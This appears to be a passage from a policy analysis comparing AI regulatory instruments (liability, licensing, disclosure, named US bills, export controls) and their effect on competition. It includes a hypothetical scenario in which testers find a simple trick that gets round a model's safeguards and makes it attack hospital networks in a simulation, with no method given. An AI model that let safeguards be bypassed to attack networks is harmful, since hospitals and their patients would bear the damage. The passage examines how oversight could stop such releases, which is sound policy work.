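Liability works better alongside other rules than alone. Lau and colleagues describe a plan by the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that combines liability with incident reporting and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. In its framework, Anthropic says a developer should not escape liability merely by complying with federal rules. A licensing law should likewise state that holding a licence is not enough to escape liability. Otherwise, developers would have less reason to fix faults the regulator missed.

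### Would licensing protect the leaders and help competitors abroad?

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would face new accusations of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Ball, who is also concerned about competition, has drafted a statute that would apply transparency duties only to the largest developers. He warns that a patchwork of state rules on matters such as training and release would particularly harm start-ups and open-source groups.

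The size of the barrier depends on who needs a licence. If the paperwork requires a team costing $25 million a year, that is 0.1% of a company's $25 billion budget, 2.5% of a $1 billion budget and 25% of a start-up's $100 million budget. A high licensing threshold would exempt the start-up, but it would also miss more of the dangerous models that small companies may be able to build as computing needs fall.

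Waiting for approval hurts new companies more than the fees do. An established developer can keep selling its previous model during a 30-day review, while a newcomer with no other product has no income. The newcomer's customers wait too, including people who might use the new model to repair software or test a drug. A regulator could help by reviewing a newcomer's first model before others in the queue.

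A requirement that applies at release gives a company little reason to leave the country, provided the law covers every model sold there, wherever the developer trained it. A requirement that applies before training is easier to avoid, because the company could train abroad and import the finished model. The regulator could block the sale of that model, but could not prevent the dangers of training it.

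The United States has some influence over computing abroad because it controls exports of the best chips. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department issued a rule in November to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. But by May the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. An administration that wants both licensing at home and chip sales to China would help the competitors that US companies fear.

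Critics also say licensing achieves little if models that anyone can download are only months behind the leaders. If the gap is six months, refusing a licence would keep an ability from most criminals for about six months. A 30-day review would use up a sixth of the leading company's advantage, or a third if the gap is three months.

This is a strong objection to relying on licensing alone, but it applies to the alternatives too. A judge in Washington can't suspend a foreign model that is already running on thousands of private computers. Even a few months can be valuable if hospitals and power companies use the time to fix the weaknesses that a new model finds. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that if dangerous abilities spread widely, society should invest massively in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

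### A dangerous model two weeks before release

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on 15 March. On 1 March its testers find a simple trick that gets round the safeguards and makes the model attack hospital networks in a simulation. The managers think a new classifier will fix the problem in time and want to keep the release date.

| Instrument | Who outside the company would know | Who could stop the release | How fast |
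|---|---|---|---|
| Licence needed for release, application pending | Regulator, if the developer must update its application | The release is unlawful without approval | No new action needed |
| Review with approval by default | Reviewing agency, on the same condition | Agency, until its deadline | Before the deadline |
| Company-wide disclosure | Whoever receives the disclosures | Nobody, without a further power | – |
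| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluator, then Commerce | Federal judge | Depends on the court |
| FRONTIER Act | Auditor, then Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Possibly the day Commerce learns of it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably nobody | Nobody before release | After an incident |
| State safety plans | The public, if the company's report mentions it | Nobody | Fines afterwards |
| Liability | Victims and their lawyers | Nobody | Damages, perhaps years later |

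Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that finished its assessment on 5 March could wait until 8 March to tell Commerce. The department would then have a week to check the finding and persuade a judge. A week might be enough, but only if the evaluator was examining this model at the right time. If assessments happened every six months, regardless of release dates, the chance of one finishing in any given two-week period would be about one in 13.

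The FRONTIER Act's auditors would be more likely to notice, because they have continuing access. They too would have 72 hours to alert Commerce, but the Secretary could then issue a provisional order without waiting for a court. A smaller developer might have no such auditor. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill cut the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, but discovering a dangerous ability in a test may not count as an incident.

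The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't help before 15 March, because it doesn't cover unreleased models. After the first real attack, the company would have up to 15 days to report it, but only if it counted as a listed incident, and an attack that a criminal directed might not count.

Commerce might still be able to use export controls, as it did against Fable 5, and this would be faster than any route in the table that needs a new order. But officials would first have to hear about the problem, and the June order barred only foreign nationals. Anthropic's draft would probably close this route, and the FRONTIER Act would stop the government from using export controls on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

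Liability might be more effective here than its row in the table suggests. The company's lawyers would know that the testers' report of 1 March would be strong evidence for anyone who later sued, and they might persuade the managers to postpone the release without any official being involved.

While a licence application was pending, the developer could not lawfully release the model, however long the regulator took to consider the new evidence. But if the regulator had approved the model in February, the company would already have permission. The licence would need a condition that suspends this permission when the developer learns something that undermines the accepted safety case. The managers could still hide the testers' report, and the regulator would not learn of it unless one of the testers told it.
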